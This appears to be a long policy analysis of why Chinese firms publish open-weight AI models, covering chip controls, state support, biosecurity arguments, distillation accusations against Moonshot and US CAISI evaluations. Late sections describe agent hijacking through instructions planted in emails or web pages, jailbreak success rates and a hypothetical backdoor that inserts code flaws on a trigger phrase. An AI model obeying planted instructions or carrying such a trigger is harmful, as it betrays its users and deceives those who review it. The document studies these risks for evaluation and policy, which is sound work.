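Rivalry sped up model development. Tsai recalled that after R1 appeared in January 2025, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its New Year holidays and slept at the office until it had a competing model. But Alibaba kept that model, Qwen 2.5 Max, closed. R1's success had a clearer effect on Baidu, which released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models later in 2025 after years of favouring closed models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* calls this a notable change, since Baidu's chief executive had publicly criticised open source.

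### Foreign customers' distrust

Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, also changed course after R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said management realised it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn something from its API and partnerships. He also gave a reason that applies particularly to Chinese companies. He said Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API".

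A customer that distrusts a Chinese provider can run the published model on its own servers or through an American host, as Airbnb does. If overcoming this distrust is an important motive for releasing weights, companies seeking business abroad should be more likely to publish than those with enough customers at home. Z.ai fits this pattern as a company seeking business abroad, and ByteDance fits it as one with a large home market. ByteDance's Doubao app had more than 100 million daily users in December 2025.

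Foreign customers who distrust a Chinese developer's servers can use its open-weight models through other hosts, but the developer may then earn nothing from them. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone host its models without sharing the revenue, so the benefits to DeepSeek are mostly wider use and a better reputation. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets it ask large hosting companies for payment, which gives it a direct commercial reason to release weights for customers who avoid its servers.

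### The dispute over computing power

Kotasthane and colleagues discuss an article in *The Hindu* in which Amit Kumar treats getting the chips to train a model and getting the chips to serve it to users as separate problems. Training requires a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, and a Chinese company can assemble them from domestic production, stockpiles and the grey market. Serving requires chips for as long as people use the model, and the number grows with every user. For a mass-market product, serving may require 10 to 100 times as many chips as training. American export controls could leave a Chinese company able to train an excellent model but unable to serve it to users worldwide. If it publishes the weights, companies with more chips can serve the model instead.

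There is evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power. In the leaked transcript, Liang estimates that China has 5 per cent of America's computing power and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money. Moonshot's lack of capacity after the launch of Kimi K3 is also consistent with a shortage. Moonshot's licence may also let it earn money when others run its model on chips it is not allowed to buy.

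Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation. They first argue that chips for serving models are not generally scarce in China, since older chips can do the work and Chinese cloud companies reportedly have idle capacity. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. Kotasthane and colleagues think DeepSeek suspended registrations in January 2025 because it had failed to plan for a sudden rush of users.

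Idle servers in a remote province do not necessarily help Moonshot, which needs large groups of fast, well-connected chips. Kotasthane and colleagues also mention pressure on Chinese cloud companies to raise their prices, which is more typical of a shortage than a surplus. Much of the evidence for idle capacity dates from 2025, before Kimi K3 overloaded Moonshot's servers.

They also argue that chip scarcity is not the main reason for open release, because companies with plenty of chips have published their models. Alibaba, with the largest cloud infrastructure in China, has published the most models, while smaller companies with fewer chips often tried to keep theirs closed. Meta published Llama although it had one of the world's largest collections of chips and faced no export controls.

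A company can have good reasons to publish weights without being short of chips, though a shortage may still affect other companies' decisions. Alibaba earns money when customers rent its servers to run Qwen, so it would have a reason to publish even with unlimited chips. Meta also did not depend on selling access to its models. Moonshot has no business comparable to Alibaba's server rental. Isolating the effect of scarcity would require comparing companies that make money in the same way but have different numbers of chips. ByteDance comes closest to a test, because it is large, has many chips by Chinese standards, and keeps its main models closed, as the scarcity explanation predicts.

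The timing better supports the Takshashila view. The main American chip controls began in October 2022, but Moonshot and Z.ai still had closed models in 2024. They switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, which suggests that a rival's example mattered at least as much as the chip shortage. The shortage may then have made an open strategy more attractive by limiting what they could earn from serving the models themselves.

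Cheung and Wang also argue that developers around the world can improve a published model, which partly makes up for China's lack of computing power. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the model too, they say, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia's software. Yang's remark that publication did not improve Moonshot's base model is evidence against the first argument, at least for large models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues analyzed test scores in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). They found that the best modified versions often matched or beat the original models, but that the advantage was largest for small models and shrank as size increased, which may explain why Moonshot's model did not benefit.

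Jin and colleagues also looked for a link between American policy and Chinese interest in open AI software. They did not study companies' decisions to publish. They counted "forks", the copies that developers make of projects on the software site GitHub, in the weeks around four American policy events. Three were rounds of export controls, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The other was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip production. For projects related to language models, the average increase in weekly forks per project was 0.143 among developers classed as Chinese and 0.012 among those classed as American:

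0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 additional forks per project per week,

or about one more fork every eight weeks. As a further check, they made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted that difference. They also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers increased their output on efficient computing relative to American researchers.

Their method for locating developers is crude. They counted every fork made between midnight and 5:59 p.m. as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The baseline for the October 2022 result was the week before the controls, which was China's National Day holiday, so activity would probably have risen afterwards anyway. Subtracting the change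 in other projects removes this effect only if the holiday affected both kinds of project equally.

A fork shows that a developer wanted to use open software, but even perfect data on forks would not explain why DeepSeek or Alibaba supplied it. Jin and colleagues therefore write that American restrictions are "associated with" the growth of open AI in China. Their results are compatible with the scarcity explanation but cannot establish that export controls caused companies to release weights.

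### State encouragement and the "Two Loops" report

The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since its national AI plan of 2017. In August 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source development at the World AI Conference in July 2026, where 29 countries founded an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

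Cheung and Wang describe several benefits for Beijing. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Developing countries that adopt Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards, an approach that the legal scholar Zhang Huibin calls "using technology to carry rules". Beijing could secure the first benefit without worldwide publication by requiring developers to give the weights to state users, but influence abroad depends on foreigners having access to the models.

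Luong's *Two Loops*, a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives an economic reason for state support of open models. In the first loop, companies publish models, other developers adapt them, and everyone builds on the results. In the second, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use the models, which produces data about real work that can improve later models. Small models connect the two loops because they are cheap to adapt and do not need the most advanced chips. One factory in Guangdong used cameras and AI to improve quality inspection and saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. Luong concludes that American export controls have little effect on the second loop because they mainly restrict training.

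The evidence for the first loop is better than for the second. Developers have published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen. The factory example shows that AI saved money, but not that the factory's data reached Alibaba or any other model developer. Luong quotes Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie, who described China's good data as "fragmented and scattered". A Guangdong factory could also use a model that was available only in China, so the second loop is more a reason to spread AI through industry than to publish weights worldwide. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the report as evidence of a deliberate doctrine. Luong calls it an open question whether China chose its approach or adapted to necessity.

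ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their best models closed, so state support has not amounted to an order to publish. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough and think Beijing took advantage of a trend it had not started. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that state support played a substantial part but was not the only cause, and might not last. In Epoch AI's data, which Luong uses, open models already outnumbered closed ones in China by 2023, two years before AI Plus.

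### Why the leading American companies stay closed

OpenAI and Anthropic would lose much more by publishing their best models than Chinese developers would. They have customers who pay a premium for those models, the chips to serve them, and less distrust to overcome in their main markets. Luong adds that their advantage depends on expensive training runs, carefully prepared data and engineering knowledge, which they guard as trade secrets. Keeping the weights closed helps protect that advantage. Fear of misuse is also a reason in some cases, such as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

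Some American companies whose main business is not selling access to models have also released weights. Meta was behind OpenAI when it released Llama and did not rely on selling access to it. It later moved towards closed models, partly because it was concerned that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories had used Llama to catch up, according to Luong. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips to run them. Amazon, which published Ergo, rents out servers. OpenAI released gpt-oss after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, but it kept its flagship model closed.

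A company's market position and sources of income therefore explain its choice better than its nationality does. Nationality still matters, because Chinese companies face chip controls and foreign distrust that American ones do not.

### What might induce a company to stop

If Chinese developers release weights mainly because they are behind their competitors, commercial success could be enough to end the practice. A company whose model was good enough to sell at a high price would lose more revenue by publishing it. The shift away from open release could happen quickly at Moonshot and is already visible at Alibaba. Alibaba would keep publishing some models to support its cloud sales, but it could limit these to smaller or older versions and still attract cloud customers.

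DeepSeek would be harder to persuade with money. Liang has tied open release to the company's culture, and he might lose researchers and respect if he closed the models. But his view of secrecy would not protect him from a legal order from Beijing, and new shareholders may eventually want a different policy.

If developers release weights because they have too few chips to serve many users themselves, stricter American export controls would increase that incentive and looser controls would reduce it. Similarly, when foreign distrust of Chinese-run services is the motive, measures that only deter Americans from using those services make open release more attractive. Measures that also prevent American companies from hosting the models would take away much of the business that open release brings.

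Cutting subsidies or raising training costs would probably reduce the number of Chinese models without changing the remaining companies' reasons to release weights. It might also make those companies easier for Beijing to control. One company's withdrawal would not stop the others from sharing their work, but if several leading laboratories closed their models, the rest would gain less from sharing and might stop too.

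If state support is decisive, a change of policy in Beijing could stop many companies from releasing weights at once. Kotasthane and colleagues name three conditions that would make this more likely. The industry would have to shrink to perhaps five to eight large companies, which Beijing could coordinate. Foreign customers would have to depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would stay without free models. And open models from other countries would have to be strong enough to keep American prices down without Chinese help. In August 2026, they thought that only the consolidation was well under way and expected gradual restrictions to begin in late 2028. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on some model weights.

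## The biosecurity case for discouraging release

The main safety argument against publishing the weights of very capable models is that they could help someone make a biological weapon. Sophie Kim's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) examines what the United States could do if Chinese open-weight models gave such help. Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates how many deaths such models might cause. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts most of the argument but would not campaign against releasing the first models to reach a dangerous level of capability.

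In its strongest form, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Lack of expertise has held back people who wanted to kill on a large scale with disease.
2. AI models are starting to supply that expertise.
3. The provider of a closed model can watch for dangerous requests and refuse them. Once the weights are public, nobody can.
4. Publication is permanent.
5. A pandemic could kill so many people that even a small rise in its probability matters.
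6. Therefore, developers should not publish the weights of models above some level of capability.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that the harm outweighs the benefits of publication, which Greenblatt questions. The second is that no easier measure would remove most of the danger, but advocates of screening DNA orders say that screening is an easier measure.

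### Aum Shinrikyo and the lack of expertise

Kim's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Two years earlier, its members had sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of their headquarters in the city's Kameido district, hoping to start an epidemic and then a world war. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials kept a sample of the liquid, but nobody tested it for bacteria until 1999.

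*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi et al., 2004) reports that the bacteria matched a strain that is used in Japan to vaccinate animals and is generally harmless to healthy people. Doctors at 39 nearby medical facilities remembered no cases of anthrax. The liquid also contained too few spores, the sprayer worked badly and sunlight probably killed some of the bacteria.

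Kim's conclusion that the group had money and motivation but lacked expertise is broadly right, though some senior members had scientific training. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and that another senior member was a doctor. They lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill in growing and handling bacteria that comes from working with them. Aum's failure therefore shows that scientific education and millions of dollars were not enough, but not that better advice in writing would have made up for that lack of practice.

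The cult may also have known that its strain was harmless. Bleek cites interviews by a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, in which two members said the group knew it had a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal by genetic engineering. Bleek considers this almost certainly beyond the group's abilities. The group had decided against ordering bacteria from a culture collection, which supplies microbes to researchers, apparently because the order could be traced. Fear of detection, as well as lack of skill, kept it from getting a dangerous strain.

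Bleek thinks that Aum would have failed at several later stages even with the right bacteria, but that much of the trouble came from mistakes another group might avoid. Rosenau, in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), took the failure as a sign of how demanding such an attack is. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, instead places Aum in a century of falling barriers to biological weapons. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people, while Aum had fewer than two dozen technical members. But Aum failed, so its example is not evidence that so few people are enough.

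Anthrax also does not normally spread from person to person, so even a successful attack in Kameido would not have started a pandemic. The case therefore provides little evidence about pandemics, the harm that matters most to the argument for discouraging release.

### What models add and what providers can stop

Kim argues that models are starting to supply expertise, citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. She acknowledges that such scores do not yet reliably mean a model can guide someone through making a weapon from start to finish.

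In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test a biological agent, and release it. This weakens the case for discouraging release but doesn't defeat it. A model could be dangerous without guiding a complete beginner through every step, if it helped someone who already has a laboratory and some training past the point where they would otherwise have given up.

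In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because the models ran on its own systems. A developer could not have done the same with a model that people had downloaded and were running themselves.

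Kim concedes that users can also trick closed models into giving dangerous answers, though she notes that the provider still has a record of the conversation. The value of keeping weights secret therefore depends on how well the provider guards its service. In 2025 Greenblatt thought it perhaps 35 per cent likely that o3, with skilful prompting, already exceeded the danger level in company safety policies, and he noted that it was on sale without the corresponding safeguards. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds much less risk when closed models are that poorly guarded.

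Open models do not entirely escape oversight, because companies that host the largest ones can keep logs. Kim acknowledges this exception in *The Open-Weight Problem*. The exception may not last, because smaller models that can run without a data centre are also improving.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent, and tests can miss some of its abilities, so there is reason to ask for good evidence of safety first. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes a sufficiently capable model could help turn viruses into weapons quickly, whereas building defences would take years even in the best case.

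However, withholding one model delays the danger only until another developer releases an equally capable one, perhaps within months. If defences take years to develop, one company's restraint will not allow enough time. The argument is therefore much stronger for a rule covering every developer near the threshold than for pressure on a single company.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the harm

Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological weapons. He expects that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than if nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards.

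The figure is an average over many possible outcomes. In most years, nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of millions of deaths. Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and supposes that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". At exactly 0.1 per cent, the result is

30 million × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths a year.

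The total would reach 100,000 only if the increase were about 0.33 per cent or some of the pandemics were worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does expect the worst events to account for much of the total. He calls the estimate quite uncertain but believes experts in the field would give a similar one.

Most of the uncertainty is about how many people would try. One commenter on the post objected that terrorists already have many simple ways to cause enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough for probabilities this low. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. There are too few past cases to settle the matter. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread anthrax or other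 airborne biological weapons: Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

Greenblatt then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range that also allows for a pandemic's wider economic damage. This puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that open weights bring economic benefits of that size, since people could still use the same models through a provider. He would consider publication harmful on these grounds alone.

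### Why he still favours openness at first

A larger danger, AI takeover, changes Greenblatt's conclusion. He puts the chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Open weights may help prevent a takeover by letting researchers outside the companies modify models and study their internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

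A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and

1.6 billion ÷ 100,000 = 16,000.

If a year of open publication reduced the risk of an AI takeover by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and open publication could instead increase the risk. Greenblatt notes that open weights may help outsiders build more powerful systems, which he considers probably harmful. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely would see little benefit to offset the deaths he estimates.

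Another commenter doubted the research benefit because he found little sign that safety researchers had used the full-size DeepSeek models. They mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could withhold their largest models and preserve most of the benefit. Greenblatt accepted that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also said that the case for openness would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

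He would not advocate publishing models at this first level of capability, and he says it would be a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to publish one without a legitimate, impartial body making the decision. But he thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against publication, and should instead press companies to test their models properly, keep their existing safety promises and remove virology from the training data of open models.

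Greenblatt thinks releasing open-weight models would probably become harmful once they can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast, or can copy and maintain themselves without human help. He is less certain about a third threshold, at which models greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons. Some people favour opposing earlier releases to set a precedent. Greenblatt is not persuaded, because it would take a lot of political effort to oppose models whose release may do more good than harm.

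### Conditional support, and the focus on China

Most people who make the biosecurity argument attach conditions to it. With one exception, the measures Kim describes would apply only if the US government concluded, for example after standardised tests, that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. She would prefer safeguards strong enough to make the measures unnecessary. Amodei says he has "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and Quartz (2026) reports that he does not consider restriction inevitable. He acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which is a reason to examine his evidence carefully but does not make the argument's premises false.

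Kim applies the argument to Chinese releases because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Another reason, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, is that leading Chinese models score about as well as Western ones on tests of biological ability but have much weaker safeguards. The weaker safeguards may matter less for open-weight models, because a determined user can usually remove them.

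None of the premises depends on a developer's nationality. If Amazon's Ergo or a future Meta model passed the threshold, its weights would be just as dangerous as Moonshot's, and an attacker could be anywhere. MacCarthy (2026) accordingly argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that American and Chinese models should face the same requirements. A policy aimed only at Chinese models would need an additional reason, such as the greater difficulty of regulating a foreign company.

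A pandemic would threaten China too, and some people in its AI industry share the concern. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November 2026 that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do harm, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### Screening DNA orders instead

Even if a model describes a virus, someone still has to make it. Researchers can order custom-made DNA, and a supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene. The institute and its research partners examined more than 200 alternatives, including laboratory equipment. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic requires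 synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies sell it in gene-length pieces. A third of these companies are in China and a quarter are in the United States.

Screening has a major advantage over limits on publication because it still works when a model's weights are already public. It works the same whether the customer got advice from Kimi, Claude or a textbook. It would also preserve the benefits of open weights, and ChinaTalk cites a British estimate that each pound spent on screening prevents £3.50 in losses.

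Screening currently has large gaps. Based on a model of an attacker's choices, IFP suggests that screening does little until more than half of suppliers take part, and that the target should be about 80 per cent. ChinaTalk says that companies with roughly 80 per cent of the world's production capacity already screen voluntarily, but this does not meet IFP's target, which counts companies rather than capacity. An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, which can be small.

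The United States issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026 that will take full effect in October 2027. It requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that private buyers are exempt. Bills in both houses of Congress would widen screening.

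Even screening every DNA order would not have stopped Aum, which used natural and vaccine strains and ordered no DNA. Suppliers that check orders against a list may also miss a harmful sequence that an AI system has newly designed. CSIS notes that the main American list of regulated agents and toxins has only 63 entries.

Screening is compatible with limits on publication, and many people support it whatever they think of those limits. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a letter in June calling for mandatory screening. RAND recommends screening alongside controls on dangerous information, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and identify who was behind it. If mandatory screening worked well, though, it would weaken the case for withholding the first models that can help amateurs. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk at that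 stage, but not once models can substantially help with advanced research into biological weapons.

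## The national-security and commercial case against Chinese models

The biosecurity argument applies to any sufficiently dangerous model, whoever made it, but many American officials object to Chinese models in particular. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration supports open-weight models but accuses Moonshot of copying American technology.

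Critics of Chinese models raise four main concerns. They say that Chinese companies copy American models by distillation, and that the published models may have hidden behaviour, weak security or political censorship. They also fear that users will come to depend on suppliers that Beijing can direct, and that cheap Chinese models will take revenue that funds American research. These concerns call for different remedies. For example, proof of copying might justify penalties against Moonshot, but it would not show that its Kimi K3 model is unsafe to use.

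### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable 5?

The accusation predates Kimi K3. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on "adversarial distillation". According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memo accused groups based in China of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models on an industrial scale. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

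Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could impose sanctions if foreign models were stealing from American companies. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that queried American models and switched between several means of access to avoid detection.

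Quartz reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones, and of using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Schwartz reported that week, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. But having the chips would not be evidence of distillation. If Moonshot trained K3 on many GB300s, that would help explain the model's quality without any copying.

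Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the Americans had no actual evidence and had ignored how soon the Chinese models followed the American ones. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but gave no examples.

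The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, also thinks the dates count against the accusation. Just Security quotes him as saying Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. In that time, Moonshot would have had to collect many of Fable 5's answers, train a very large model on them and test the result.

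In his article on K3, Lambert concludes that distillation from closed American models made at most a relatively small contribution, and he credits steady work on data, model design and training. Moonshot says such changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, similarly argues that distillation alone can hardly explain how close K3 came to the best American models, although he considers it a problem the government should address.

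The dates do not rule out all copying. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, or distilled older American models over a longer period. Kratsios's description of the platform referred to American models in general. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers K3 somewhat distilled, which is compatible with Lambert's view that distillation contributed little.

The Decoder finds indirect support for the accusation in K3's weak results on cyber tasks. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It took full control of the target in none of 41 tests of software flaws, while the best models did so in an average of 20. Anthropic's safeguards block many cyber requests,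 so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn less about attacks than about ordinary programming. However, a shortage of computing power or a decision to focus on other skills could also explain the results.

Just Security calls the allegations unproven. The best evidence would be records of the suspicious requests, showing when Moonshot made them and how many answers it received. Without them, it is plausible that Moonshot distilled American models to some extent, but the claim that K3's quality comes from Fable 5 is not well supported.

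### The remedy in trade law

Just Security argues that the government should not use national-security powers to enforce a company's intellectual property rights. Anthropic could instead complain to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that investigates unfair import practices, including the theft of trade secrets. The commission can bar imports of infringing goods or order companies to stop selling those already in the country. A complainant must present evidence, and the accused company can respond to it.

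This procedure would test the accusation better than posts on X, but it may not work for downloaded weights. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's authority covers physical articles but not data sent over the internet. Anthropic would also have to show which right Moonshot had infringed. Distillation differs from stealing the weights because it uses answers that the provider supplies to its customers. A claim that Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service might be simpler, but Anthropic would need a court that could enforce its judgment against a company in Beijing.

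### Anthropic's own position

In late July, Amodei responded on Anthropic's website to reports that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposed such a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the models are open or whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

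He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as their developers intended. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, wherever the model comes from. But a ban on use by American businesses would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei therefore proposes that the United States take three other measures: stop sales and smuggling of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, deter industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require Beijing's agreement. Anthropic did not sign the technology industry's letter in support of open weights, though Amodei agrees with much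 of it. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

In his view, distillation is a national-security problem because it partly defeats the chip controls. It takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American leaders despite having fewer chips. This argument would apply equally to a Chinese company that distilled Fable and kept its own model closed.

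Just Security suspects that Anthropic wants to remove Chinese competitors by having the government ban their models based on unproven distillation claims. Anthropic's post calls for policies to deter distillation. It does not ask for a ban, but it does not specify the penalties, so a ban on a particular company's models remains possible. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes that it suits a well-funded company like Anthropic.

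### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One set of tests measured "agent hijacking". An agent is a model that can act on a user's behalf, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker hijacks an agent by putting instructions in a message or web page that the agent follows instead of its user's. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. V3.1 sent the phishing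 emails in 48 per cent of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A successful hijacking harms the company that uses the agent, while a jailbreak mainly helps a user who wants to do harm.

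On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates for V3.1 were fairly low, at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI found a larger difference between languages when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with an expanded set of questions. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). This bias could matter a great deal to a publisher of Chinese-language textbooks, but probably not to a company that uses the model to write software.

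Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the first evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation showed that certain DeepSeek models were insecure, but it did not show that foreign models in general are. By July 2026, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* had reported that this Chinese model may be more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, though it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models.

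CAISI is part of a department that promotes American AI, but it has also published results in DeepSeek's favour. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that V4 Pro cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models but reported no results on security or censorship. The September 2025 figures therefore cannot be applied to DeepSeek's current models.

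None of these findings is evidence of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the developer planted on purpose. In principle, a developer could train a model to write sound code unless the prompt contains a particular phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. Reviewers cannot read weights as they can source code, and ordinary tests might not include the phrase. This risk is a good reason not to use a model from an untrusted developer on military systems, even without evidence that any Chinese company has planted such a backdoor.

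### Risks of the service and risks of the weights

Many warnings about Chinese AI concern the developers' apps and APIs rather than the models they publish. A company that runs the weights on its own servers or through an American host keeps customer data away from the developer, but other risks remain.

| Risk | With the Chinese company's service | With weights hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees the user's data | Yes | No, unless the surrounding software sends it |
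| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes | Not the existing copy, but it can withhold the next version |
| Political bias learned in training | Yes | Yes, unless further training removes it |
| Hijacking and jailbreaks | Yes | Yes, though the host can add filters and limit what an agent may do |
| A planted backdoor | Possible | Possible, though the host can limit the damage |
| Lost sales for American model developers | Yes | Yes, though an American host may earn the money |

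Ticong notes that the political bias also appears when users run DeepSeek's weights locally. A rule that moved American customers from Chinese servers to American ones would therefore protect their data but do little about censorship or hijacking. Since a poorly secured American model is vulnerable to hijacking in the same way, a minimum security standard for agents would address hijacking more directly than a rule based on nationality.

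### Dependence on the next release

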